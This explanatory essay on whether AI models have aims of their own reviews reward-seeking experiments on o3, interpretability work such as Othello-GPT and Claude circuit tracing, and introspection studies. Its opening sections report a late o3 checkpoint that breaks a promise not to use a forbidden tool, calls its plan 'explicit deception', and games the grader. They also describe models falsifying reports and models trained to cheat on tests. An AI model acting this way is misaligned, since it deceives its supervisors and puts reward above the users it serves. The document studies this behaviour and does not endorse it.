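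The researchers made two versions of the same checkpoint and trained each on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. In one version's documents, the grader preferred Python code that builds lists in a single compact line, while users preferred longer loops. In the other version's documents, these preferences were swapped. The documents described only what each party preferred, not how AI models behave, so the models had no behaviour to copy. Both versions then wrote code. A model that served users would write loops after training on the first set of documents and compact lines after the second, while one that sought reward would do the opposite.

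Reversing both preferences mattered because a model told only about the grader might assume that users wanted the same thing. In early tests, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured compact lines. It concluded that the leadership must support European law, and wrote its code in compact lines.

The researchers set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and invented European regulations, and set those three against one another. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader on average. Results for pairs without the grader changed much less, so the model wasn't simply becoming more obedient to every authority. The trend was clear on some evaluations, such as short Python tasks, but weak and mixed on two others.

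Another experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then found that it could finish the task only by using it. One version had learned that the grader rewarded finishing at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise:

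| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

At the early checkpoint, the odds of breaking the promise differed between the two versions by a factor of about 2. At the late checkpoint, they differed by a factor of about 68, with odds of 87 to 13 in one version and 9 to 91 in the other. In one transcript that the researchers chose as an illustration, the late model described its plan as "explicit deception" in its written reasoning and then went ahead with it. The gap also widened in a test in which the model could falsify official reports.

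These results come close to the test for a difference-making cause, since changing what the model believed about the grader changed what it did. The method also worked fairly well on models with known loyalties, which the researchers had trained to please a particular party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. Tests on models that outside researchers had trained to cheat gave further support. On one choice of coding style, the grader's average pull was 86 percentage points for a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

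This is limited evidence about other models. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, and Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation. In December 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* by vigji reported an attempt to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. The two models were trained differently, so this doesn't refute the o3 finding, but it counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always makes models seek reward.

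### Why such a trait might spread

Researchers have begun to study which training pressures make a trait more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring those pressures, which the researchers tested on several training set-ups and models. *Physics of RL* proposes that diversity in training is one such pressure and makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

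Training a model in more environments could favour working out what the grader checks over learning tricks that each work in only one environment. Suppose each environment has one such trick, and training consists of 10,000 practice runs split evenly among the environments. With 10 environments, the model practises 1,000 times in each and has plenty of opportunity to learn each trick. With 1,000 environments, it practises only 10 times in each. In both cases, working out what the grader checks can earn reward in all 10,000 runs.

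*Physics of RL* supports the hypothesis with a simplified mathematical model. In this model, enough variety can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant by the end of training even if it is very rare at the start. For each tenfold drop in the starting rate, variety must increase by about the same factor to offset it.

The argument explains why training might favour a general strategy over narrow tricks, but it doesn't by itself explain why training would favour seeking reward over doing what people intend, because "find out what the user wants and do it" is also a general strategy. The two strategies conflict only when the grader rewards something other than what people want, for example when a program passes the tests without working. The outcome should therefore depend on how often training includes such cases, as well as on how varied the training is.

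### Is an unintended aim the system's own?

The developers of o3 didn't want a model that broke promises to get a higher score from a grader. The grader is only a scoring program and has no goals of its own. If a borrowed goal must come from someone who already has it, it is hard to say who this one came from.

But an unintended tendency isn't necessarily a goal. A car with worn tyres may pull to the left although nobody wants it to, and going left isn't the car's goal. Unlike the car's pull, the late o3 checkpoint's behaviour changed with its beliefs about what would earn reward. It broke promises when it believed that this would score well and mostly kept them when it believed the opposite.

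The model's aim of scoring well is less independent of its developers than it may first appear, because they built a process that strengthened whatever scored well. A sceptic could say that they specified this aim by mistake, which is partly right. But they meant the score to measure good work. Nobody asked the model to pursue a high score at the expense of good work, and the same process could have produced a model that did not do this. Similarly, a pupil who learns to please examiners instead of learning history is responding to incentives that the school set up, but pleasing examiners is still the pupil's aim.

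Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, offer a standard that fits such cases: behaviour is authentic when it comes from what the individual system has experienced and learned. It can be up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off a table, but not whether it sheds hair. They deny authenticity to single-celled organisms, whose reactions seem to depend on their kind and not on individual learning. The self-maintenance tradition, by contrast, treats the bacterium as a clear case of having goals of one's own. o3's tendency to follow the grader does come from that model's own trials and rewards, although every copy of the checkpoint shares the same history. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also require that behaviour not result from manipulation, and the fact that nobody was trying to install this tendency supports calling it authentic.

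Training a model on its own judgments does not necessarily make its aims more its own. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, rate its own answers from 0 to 9 with no criteria, and used the ratings as rewards. All 60 runs produced somewhat different models. Some claimed human-like feelings, one took on the identity of the "Guardian Angel of China", and one learned to announce that its answer deserved full marks. No person chose these results, and the model hardly did either. The runs started with the same weights and used the same prompts in the same order, though half worded the request for a rating differently. Among runs with the same wording, the differences must have come largely from chance during training.

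An aim therefore doesn't become the system's own just because nobody intended it or because the system generates its own rewards. How the aim affects the system's behavior matters more. The evidence suggests that o3 has an aim that can override a promise and adjust to new information, which makes it more than a fixed habit. There is weaker evidence that this aim belongs to a coherent set of goals, which Butlin requires for desire, because the aim's strength varied between coding evaluations. If the model sought reward when writing code but not in ordinary conversation, it could have a goal in Butlin's minimal sense without desiring reward.

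## Evidence of internal representation and planning

The evidence that o3 aimed at a high score came from its behaviour, and behaviour doesn't show what inner states produced it. Researchers can look for such states directly by reading a network's activations and changing them during a forward pass.

### Reading and changing activations

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read one property of the input from a network's activations. It is a separate program and leaves the network unchanged. Suppose a network has two activations, *a*₁ and *a*₂, after it processes the subject of a sentence. Training on many labelled sentences might give a probe that computes this score:

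*s* = *a*₁ + *a*₂

A positive score indicates a plural subject, and a negative score a singular one. The formula 1 ÷ (1 + *e*⁻ˢ) turns the score, *s*, into the probe's estimate of the probability that the subject is plural. If the activations are 3 and 1, the score is 4 and the estimate is 98 per cent.

The activations therefore contain the information, but the network might never use it. To find out, researchers change the activations and see what happens to the output. They have several ways to do this:

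- *Ablation* removes something. Subtracting 2 from both activations leaves 1 and −1. The score is now 0, so the probe can't tell singular from plural. The difference between the two activations is still 2, so any information it carries survives.
- *Activation patching* swaps in activations from another run. Researchers might save the activations for "key" and insert them while the network processes "keys".
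- *Steering* pushes the activations in a chosen direction. Subtracting 4 from both leaves −1 and −3, and the probe now gives a 98 per cent probability that the subject is singular.

*Circuit tracing* follows the effects of one inner state on the next, through to the output. Single units can be hard to interpret, so researchers usually first train a second network to describe the activations as a combination of *features*, only a few of which are active at once. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) describes one common method, the sparse autoencoder, as unsupervised, meaning that researchers don't specify the features in advance. They work out afterwards what each feature responds to, usually by reading the passages that activate it.

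### Three tests for a representation

Engineers often call any activation a representation, but philosophers usually require more. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding turns three conditions widely accepted in the philosophy of cognitive science into tests for neural networks. The activations must carry information about a property, the network must use that information to do its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property.

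Harding imagines a model that wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. Someone might explain the mistake by saying that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation is true only if some state inside the model represents a word's part of speech, and that state represented "waltzes" as a verb.

Verb agreement, as in "The keys to the cabinet are", has given researchers a way to run all three tests.

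Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, tested for information in an LSTM, an older type of language model that processes one word at a time and carries a memory forward. In sentences where the model later gave the correct verb form the higher probability, a probe on its memory identified the correct grammatical number (singular or plural) 91 per cent of the time on average. Tests for the presence of information are the easiest to pass, because a model's activations may hold as much information as the sentence itself, and a powerful enough probe could compute the number itself.

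In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) tested whether BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words, uses the information about grammatical number in its internal representations. They trained a probe to recover number, erased the direction it relied on, and repeated this with new probes until no probe of that kind could recover it. BERT then got more verbs wrong, and the drop in accuracy matched the amount of information lost.

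Harding warns that erasing one kind of information can damage others. If BERT had also lost the information about which noun was the subject, its mistakes would not be evidence of how it uses number. Lasri and colleagues had a good check for this, because BERT encodes number differently for nouns and verbs. Erasing the verb encoding at the noun, or the noun encoding at the verb's position, did little harm. The effects also came in the expected order. Erasing number at the noun mattered only up to layer 8, and erasing it at the missing verb mattered only after layer 9, once the information had moved there. Most of that information passed through other words. Preventing the verb's position from taking information directly from the noun lowered accuracy by about 10 per cent, while preventing every word from doing so lowered it by up to 40 per cent.

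The LSTM also gives evidence of misrepresentation. When it went on to prefer the wrong verb, the probe found the subject's correct grammatical number only 65 per cent of the time, and the information was often already wrong just after the subject. Giulianelli and colleagues paused the model at that point, nudged its activations towards the correct number, and let it continue. Its accuracy rose from 78.1 to 85.4 per cent, removing a third of its errors. In grammatical but nonsensical sentences, it rose from 70.7 to 75.6 per cent. At least some of the wrong verbs therefore came from an internal state that misrepresented the subject's number. The remaining errors may have had other causes, or the nudge may have been too weak.

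Some philosophers don't require the misrepresentation test. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, leaves it out because representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds it redundant for an account of belief. Millière and Buckner keep it but think experiments can't settle whether a state passes without a theory of what the state is supposed to track, such as a selection-based theory of meaning. Someone who rejects those theories can still accept that the state plays a causal role, which is enough for activity in the causal sense.

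### Othello-GPT

Grammatical number has two values, and the subject usually shows which one applies, so a representation of a complicated state that never appears in the input would be stronger evidence. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, looked for such a representation using the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour, so one disc can change colour many times in a game.

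Othello-GPT is a small transformer trained to predict the next move in 20 million random legal games of Othello. Its only input was a list of squares, such as F5, D6, C3, with no rules and no indication that there was a board. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time. To rule out memorisation, researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy's error rate on games it had never seen was still only 0.02 per cent.

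They then trained probes to read the state of each square from the activations. Simple linear probes, like the one in the two-activation example, were wrong about at least 20 per cent of squares. Probes with an extra layer were wrong about only 1.7 per cent when trained on the network's best layer. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a probe might recover the list of moves from the activations, learn the rules of Othello during its own training, and work out the board itself. But a network with random weights also preserves some information about the moves, and the same type of probe was wrong about a quarter of the squares there. Othello-GPT, rather than the probe, therefore probably did most of the computation needed to work out the board.

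*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the finding with a story. While playing Othello, you keep hearing calls that nearly always name legal next moves. You then find two sorts of seeds laid out in a grid that matches your board exactly. This suggests that the caller is using the seeds to keep track of the game, though the seeds might play no part in the calls. You could test this by swapping one seed for the other sort and listening for a different call.

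Li and colleagues ran the equivalent experiment. They kept the probe fixed and used gradient descent to adjust the activations, instead of the weights, until the probe read a chosen square differently, for example as black instead of white. They had to repeat the edit in later layers, because the network partly restored the original disc from information they had not changed. Then they compared its predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board. If eight moves were legal there, they took the network's top eight and counted both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed:

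| Edited position | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Possible in a legal game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Impossible in any legal game | 2.59 | 0.06 |

The impossible positions are the most convincing part of this experiment because they could not have appeared in training, yet the network's predictions followed the edited board. The researchers also edited squares one at a time to see which ones affected a given prediction. In nearly every case, these were the squares that made the move legal.

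The linear probes failed because the researchers had looked for the wrong categories. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network encodes each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A black disc therefore changes category after every move, even if it isn't flipped. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" worked well, and adding or subtracting the corresponding directions was enough to control the network's moves. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the network uses different categories from the ones the researcher tested.

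The result also holds for other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. All of them learned the layout of the board, and the features they learned were very similar.

### A board built from local rules

Later work suggests that Othello-GPT learned a large number of rules that each apply to one part of the board, rather than learning the rules of Othello as a person does. For example, one unit becomes active when a player has just moved to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied. It pushes the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "belongs to the player who just moved". The same pattern elsewhere on the board needs a different unit. The rule is also unreliable because it does not depend on who owned B4 and C4 before the move, but later layers usually correct the resulting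 errors.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first updating the board and then using it to predict legal moves. Both steps seem to involve local rules. Hundreds of units in the middle and later layers respond to arrangements of discs that make one particular move legal. When researchers switched off such units in the middle layers, the probability of that move fell by 1.5 per cent on average, while the probabilities for other squares hardly changed.

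The transformer design may partly explain this patchwork. A person updates a mental board after every move, but Othello-GPT has to reconstruct the position from the list of moves every time, in very few steps. This is because it finishes computing the board only around its fifth layer, and the early layers at the next move have no access to what later layers computed at the previous one.

These findings show that the network's knowledge of Othello is much less general than a person's, but the network still represents the board. Its local rules produce a board state, and the edits show that its predictions depend on that state. This is evidence of activity in the causal sense. It provides little evidence about the source sense, since the moves in the input trigger the activity, and none about ownership, because the network predicts legal moves in random games rather than choosing moves to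 win.

### From Dallas to Austin

Othello-GPT has 25 million weights and only predicts moves in Othello. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) looks for intermediate steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chatbot model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answers "Austin". It could have memorised the link between Dallas and Austin, or it could first identify the state as Texas and then recall its capital.

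The researchers built a replacement model that approximately reproduces Claude's activations using 30 million features. For a given prompt, they computed which active features contributed to which others, discarded the minor contributions, and grouped related features. The resulting graph contained a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "say Austin". It also contained a shortcut from "Dallas" to "say Austin", so Claude seems to use both paths at once.

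A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about Claude, so the researchers tested it by changing activations in Claude itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. When the researchers suppressed "Texas" and activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

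This is strong evidence that an internal representation of Texas helped produce the answer. The word "Texas" is in neither the prompt nor the reply, and replacing the representation changed the answer to match. However, the researchers suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal value, which is more drastic than removing them. They also found their graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases, so the experiment shows that such steps occur but not how often.

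### Planning a rhyme

In the Dallas example, the intermediate state affects the next word, but planning requires a state that concerns something further ahead. Lindsey and colleagues tested for planning by having Claude complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected to find that it composed most of the line freely and looked for a rhyme only at the end.

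Researchers found active features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated these candidates, which in turn raised the probability of "rabbit" as the final word. The researchers then suppressed both candidates and activated a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. This changed the final word only when they did it at the line break.

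In a random sample of 25 poems, activating the feature for a chosen word made the line end with that word 70 per cent of the time. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

An early internal state can influence the final word without affecting the words in between. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, therefore tested for two kinds of planning. In forward planning, an early state influences the final word. In backward planning, it also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to the final one, as when a poet mentions hunger to prepare for the word "rabbit".

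Hanna and Ameisen studied Alibaba's open Qwen3 models. At the end of a couplet's first line, they activated features for a different rhyme at seven times their normal strength. In models with 8 to 14 billion weights, this changed the rhyme at the end of the second line, which is evidence of forward planning. It also changed the words in the middle of that line. To test for backward planning, in which a model chooses earlier words to lead to the rhyme, they gave the models these middle words without activating the features. The models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60 per cent of the time, so the middle words did not reliably lead to the new one. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models lack strong backward planning. Lindsey and colleagues report backward planning in Claude. The different results may be due to the models or the tests.

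Maar and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, used a simpler method that doesn't need a replacement model or its features, and tested it on models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. For each of two rhymes, they averaged the activations from many lines that shared it, then used these averages to steer a model from one rhyme to the other. Applying the change at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break, also shifted the rhymes.

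### When steering finds no plan

Steering doesn't always reveal a plan. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to repeat the experiment with "rabbit" and "green" on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. Changing rhyme features at the line break made the injected word the *first* word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme six words later stayed the same. The steering was therefore strong enough to affect the model, but its effect lasted only one token.

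Jacopin then replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a nearly identical poem that had a different rhyme. This method doesn't depend on finding the right features. It changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. In these small models, steering could change the rhyming word only right before the model produced it, as one would expect from improvisation.

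Jacopin thinks this limits the original finding but does not refute it, because the models were much smaller than Claude and the features were found with a different method. Hanna and Ameisen also found that steering redirected the rhyme only in their larger models. These results suggest that this kind of planning appears as models get larger, though nobody has compared small and large models with the same tools used on Claude.

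Jacopin's work also shows how steering can mislead. Random features, like the rhyme features, had their greatest effect right before the output, because nothing comes afterwards to dilute it. The place where steering works best may therefore be where any intervention would work best, and not where the model chooses a rhyme. The size of the effect is more informative. In Gemma 2 2B, the rhyme features raised the probability of the injected word to 48 per cent, while no random feature raised the probability of the word it most promoted above 0.0004 per cent.

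Even a large steering effect shows only that a state can change the output, not that the model normally uses that state. Steering is better evidence that the model uses a state when the state is already active in ordinary runs, when suppressing it also changes the output, and when the new output fits what the state represents. The "rabbit" features meet all these conditions. This leaves open whether such interventions could produce impressive results too easily.

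### Look-ahead in chess and Sokoban

Games make planning easier to check, because there is often a definite best sequence of moves. Chess programs usually look ahead by explicitly trying out moves and replies. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero without that search, so it had to propose a move in a single forward pass. The study used positions with one clearly best line of play. A probe on the network's activations predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy. The researchers also swapped in activations from a slightly altered position, and this affected the network's choice unusually strongly when the swapped activations were at squares involved in future moves.

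In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) found more extended plans in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. A box pushed into a corner is stuck there, so mistakes can be permanent. The network learned from rewards alone, with no built-in planning procedure. Using probes, the researchers could read where it would later move and push boxes, and editing these internal plans changed its route. The network also solved more puzzles when given extra time to compute before its first move.

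These results are stronger evidence of planning than the rhymes in one respect, because the networks' inner states concern the consequences of actions and not just an upcoming word. Their success shows that training can produce look-ahead without anyone programming it. Because both networks trained on a single game, it doesn't show that a chatbot looks ahead in the same way when it plans a journey.

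### How far planning goes in one forward pass

The experiments establish that trained networks have internal states, distinct from their inputs and outputs, that affect behaviour in ways predictable from what the states represent. Changing a network's internal representation of an Othello disc from white to black changes which moves it predicts, and replacing an internal representation of Texas with one of California changes which capital a network names. Such states are good candidates for difference-making causes.

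The evidence for planning within a single forward pass is more limited. Claude can combine two facts in one pass, and the chess network can take account of a move two turns ahead. When Claude writes a rhyming line, it produces candidate rhyme words in a single pass at the line break, then carries out the plan over several more passes, which can read what the earlier pass stored. The Sokoban network runs through several internal steps before each move, so its longer plans don't show what one pass through a transformer can do.

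None of this amounts to laying out a long series of actions in one forward pass, comparing it with alternatives and revising it. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can compute before producing the next token. An agent system can write down its plans and reread them, so it doesn't need to fit them into one pass.

A planned rhyme is also tentative. In Shkolnikov's guessing game, a chatbot could lean towards 7 without having chosen it. Similarly, Claude leaned towards both "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, and the final word still depended on later passes. But this lean was strong enough that replacing it usually changed how the line ended.

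The rhyme is also some evidence of activity in the source sense. By the time Claude writes "rabbit", part of the cause is a state the model itself formed several words earlier. But the episode as a whole began outside the model, with a user's request for a couplet. For the same reason, the planned word works like a goal for the line but is not evidence that the model has a goal of its own.

Researchers would have a better chance of finding activity in the ownership sense by studying an aim that nobody asked for, such as o3's pursuit of a high score. They could search for an inner state that is active when the model expects a reward for cheating, and suppress it. If the model then kept its promises and still wrote good code, they would have found the part of the mechanism that produces the aim. If its coding also got worse, they might only have damaged the model.

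## Whether models can detect and report their own states

Even if researchers found the inner state behind o3's pursuit of a high score, the model might have no access to it. Someone who notices that they are angry can put off answering a letter instead of sending an angry reply. Similarly, a model that could detect one of its aims and hold back from acting on it as a result would come closer to activity in the ownership sense than a model that only had the aim. Self-monitoring alone isn't enough, though. An engine's rev limiter cuts the fuel when the engine runs too fast, but like a thermostat, it serves someone else's goal.

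Asking a chatbot about its inner states is not a good test, because it may only be repeating the way people write about theirs.

### A causal definition of introspection

On a causal definition, a model's report about itself is introspective only if the state it describes caused the report by a route inside the model. A report doesn't count if the model inferred it from text it had already written, or copied it from what people usually say.

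Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The model's report of its state must be accurate. The report must also depend on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different report. A chatbot that calls itself a transformer fails this condition if it only learned to say so in training. The state must influence the report from inside the model, which excludes a model that infers from its own strange replies that a user has tricked it. Finally, the model must register the state before putting it into words. If researchers push a model towards the word "love" and it finishes the sentence "I am thinking about" with "love", the push may only have selected the last word. Lindsey has only indirect evidence that models meet this condition.

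### Injecting a concept

In experiments first published in October 2025, Lindsey added a pattern representing a known concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything. To find the pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations for the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. If there were only two activations, with values of 5 and 1 for bread and averages of 2 and 2 for other words, the pattern would be 3 and −1. Injecting it at strength 2 would add 6 to the first activation and subtract 2 from the second while the model processed the question and replied.

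The model was told in the prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts", and was asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent, reported a detection before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported detecting one. A model with a false alarm rate of 3 per cent would have only about a 5 per cent chance of giving no false alarms in 100 trials.

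In most trials, the model did not report the injected concept. Weak injections often went unnoticed, and strong ones could make the model incoherent. In one trial, Lindsey injected the concept "ocean". The model denied detecting anything, then added that the ocean remained calm, so the concept had affected its words without the model reporting it.

To test whether injection simply makes a model more likely to answer yes, Lindsey injected the same patterns before unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. Lindsey also tested whether the model was claiming detections as an excuse to talk about the concept. When the prompt let it discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, it still succeeded in 18 per cent of trials. But when Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without telling it what to look for, just 2 of 50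 replies suggested introspection.

Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best of the nine released Claude models that Lindsey tested. Among the others, more capable models were not consistently better. Models that had only been pretrained often gave false alarms and did no better with an injection than without one.

### Which words does a model treat as its own?

Another of Lindsey's experiments is more relevant to ownership. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as the model's reply, then asked the model whether it had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations *before* that reply, the model more often accepted the word as intentional. Injecting an unrelated concept, or injecting "bread" only after the reply, did not have the same effect.

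The model's answer therefore depended partly on its state before the word appeared, not only on whether the word suited the conversation. This is a modest version of what Keshet calls self-attributed action. The model was also easily fooled into accepting as its own a word that somebody else had written, and it made up a reason why the word had come to mind.

Models also have some control over their inner states. Lindsey told them to copy out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about aquariums. The activation pattern for "aquariums" was stronger when they were told to think about them, but it was often above its usual level even when they were told not to. Lindsey notes that this control may not require introspection, since the instruction could affect the activations without the model detecting the result.

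### Detecting an injection without knowing what it is

Three groups tested open models in 2026: Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*; Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*; and Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. All three found that models could detect injections, but the rates varied greatly with the layer and the prompt:

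| Study | Model | Injections detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | About 20%, counting only those it also named | 0 of 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | 4% to 54%, depending on the layer | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | 4% to 32%, depending on the layer | 0 of 50 |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.3% with a plain prompt, 39.9% with an explanatory one | 0.2% and 0.8% |
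| Macar and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | 39% at a good setting | 0% |

The open models were much worse at naming the concept. Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 different concepts, and neither model named more than 14 per cent of them correctly at any layer. "Apple" made up 75 per cent of Qwen's wrong guesses. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones could take more than 40. Stopping the injection before the reply began hardly changed detection, but at later layers the model mentioned the right concept much less often. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. The continuing injection then sometimes pushes them towards the right word.

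Their controls also showed a bias towards saying yes. At many layers, the models were as likely to report an injection in another model as in themselves. Even at one of the better settings, Qwen claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29 per cent of trials. It reported injections in itself more often, so bias doesn't explain the whole effect, but it makes a yes weak evidence without a comparison question.

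Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected concepts only while the model processed the opening exchange of a conversation, and removed them before asking whether any had been injected. They fixed the text of that exchange in advance, so the model could not have inferred the injection from its own words. With a plain prompt, the model almost always answered no. Yet after an injection its middle and later layers strongly favoured yes, and the last few layers suppressed this. Adding a document that explained how a model could have access to its earlier states raised the detection rate to 39.9 per cent. The same document made a 70-billion-weight Llama model less accurate, so it does not reliably help.

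This model could also pick some of the injected concepts from a list of nine. It identified "programming" almost every time but never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that traces of a concept can survive in the activations and affect the answer without the model recognising them as an injection.

Macar and colleagues found part of the mechanism in Gemma. Some features, which they call gates, normally promote the answer "No". An injection activates many earlier features that suppress the gates, so the model can answer "Yes". When the researchers reset the most important gates to their normal level during an injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. The pretrained version of Gemma answered "Yes" about 40 per cent of the time whether or not there was an injection. In another model, Olmo, the ability to tell the difference appeared after training on pairs of better and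 worse answers.

The same study suggests that training can also hide the ability. Models learn to refuse some requests, and perhaps to deny having thoughts. Removing the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, at a weaker injection strength, and raised false alarms from 0 to 7.3 per cent.

### Is it more than an alarm?

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that these models may be detecting irregularities in general. In every injection trial, someone has changed the activations and the model is also in an unusual state. To separate the two, the researchers added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept.

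Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injection in these trials too. In a follow-up test, the models chose between an injection, a manipulated prompt and no intervention. Llama did little better than chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen mostly chose no intervention. Neither could reliably tell an injection from a manipulated prompt.

This is good evidence that the reports do not track injections specifically, but it doesn't show that they fail the causal definition. In Lindsey's main experiment, the prompt is the same with and without an injection, so only a change in the activations can explain why the model starts its answer differently. A prompt about an obsession also changes the activations, so a model that reports something unusual in both cases could be right both times. Similarly, someone who feels dizzy may not know whether the heat or a new medicine caused it. Singh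 and colleagues accept that a genuine monitor could fail to identify where its states came from.

Their stricter requirement is that the model must represent its own state *as* its own. They imagine a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number gets too high. It could be very accurate, but nothing in it would represent the activations as its own. The mechanism in Gemma is more complicated because it combines weak signals from many features, but nothing found so far shows that it does more than such a program. It has therefore not been shown that Gemma meets Lindsey's condition that a model must register a state before describing it.

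### Privileged access

Another objection is that introspection should give a model an advantage over outsiders, called privileged access. Siyuan Song and colleagues count a process as introspective only if it yields more reliable information about the model than someone without special knowledge could get with the same amount of computation. A model that learns about itself by rereading its replies doesn't have privileged access, because anyone else could read them too.

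Several apparent successes fail this test. Li Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups according to the activations they produced in a model, then had the model learn the grouping from examples. The model did well, but it could have done so by judging the sentences rather than detecting its own activations, because the sentences described right and wrong actions, such as telling a baby that one loved or hated her. When Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment with a grouping based on an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to the sentences' meaning, accuracy fell almost to what a model would get by always choosing the more common group.

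Felix Binder and colleagues found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour predicted that behaviour better than a different model trained on the same facts. Lindsey reports that Song and colleagues found that models predict one another better the more alike they are, and that a model's advantage in predicting itself was no larger than this similarity would suggest.

A 2025 experiment by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues provides stronger evidence that models can report their own states. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions in which each factor had a randomly assigned importance. For example, a model choosing between flats might learn to treat size as three times as important as noise. The models could then report fairly accurately how much each factor counted, without seeing any of their own choices, and further training made their reports more accurate. Because the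 importance of each factor was random, the models could not have inferred it from what people usually prefer.

As Singh and colleagues point out, Plunkett's team acknowledged that the reports might come from stored knowledge. Training could have taught a model both a habit and a fact about that habit. Similarly, people can know they are stingy without noticing what goes on in their heads when they refuse to lend money. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can know something about its own dispositions, but weaker evidence that it observes its states while making a decision.

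### A correct sum and a false explanation

Models also give confident explanations of their own thinking that are wrong. Lindsey and colleagues, in their circuit-tracing study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, examined how the model added 36 and 59. It used two routes at once:

1. One route estimated the size of the answer. Roughly 36 plus roughly 60 gives something near 92.
2. The other worked out only the last digit. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

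The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. The estimate could be wrong by up to 4 in either direction without changing the result.

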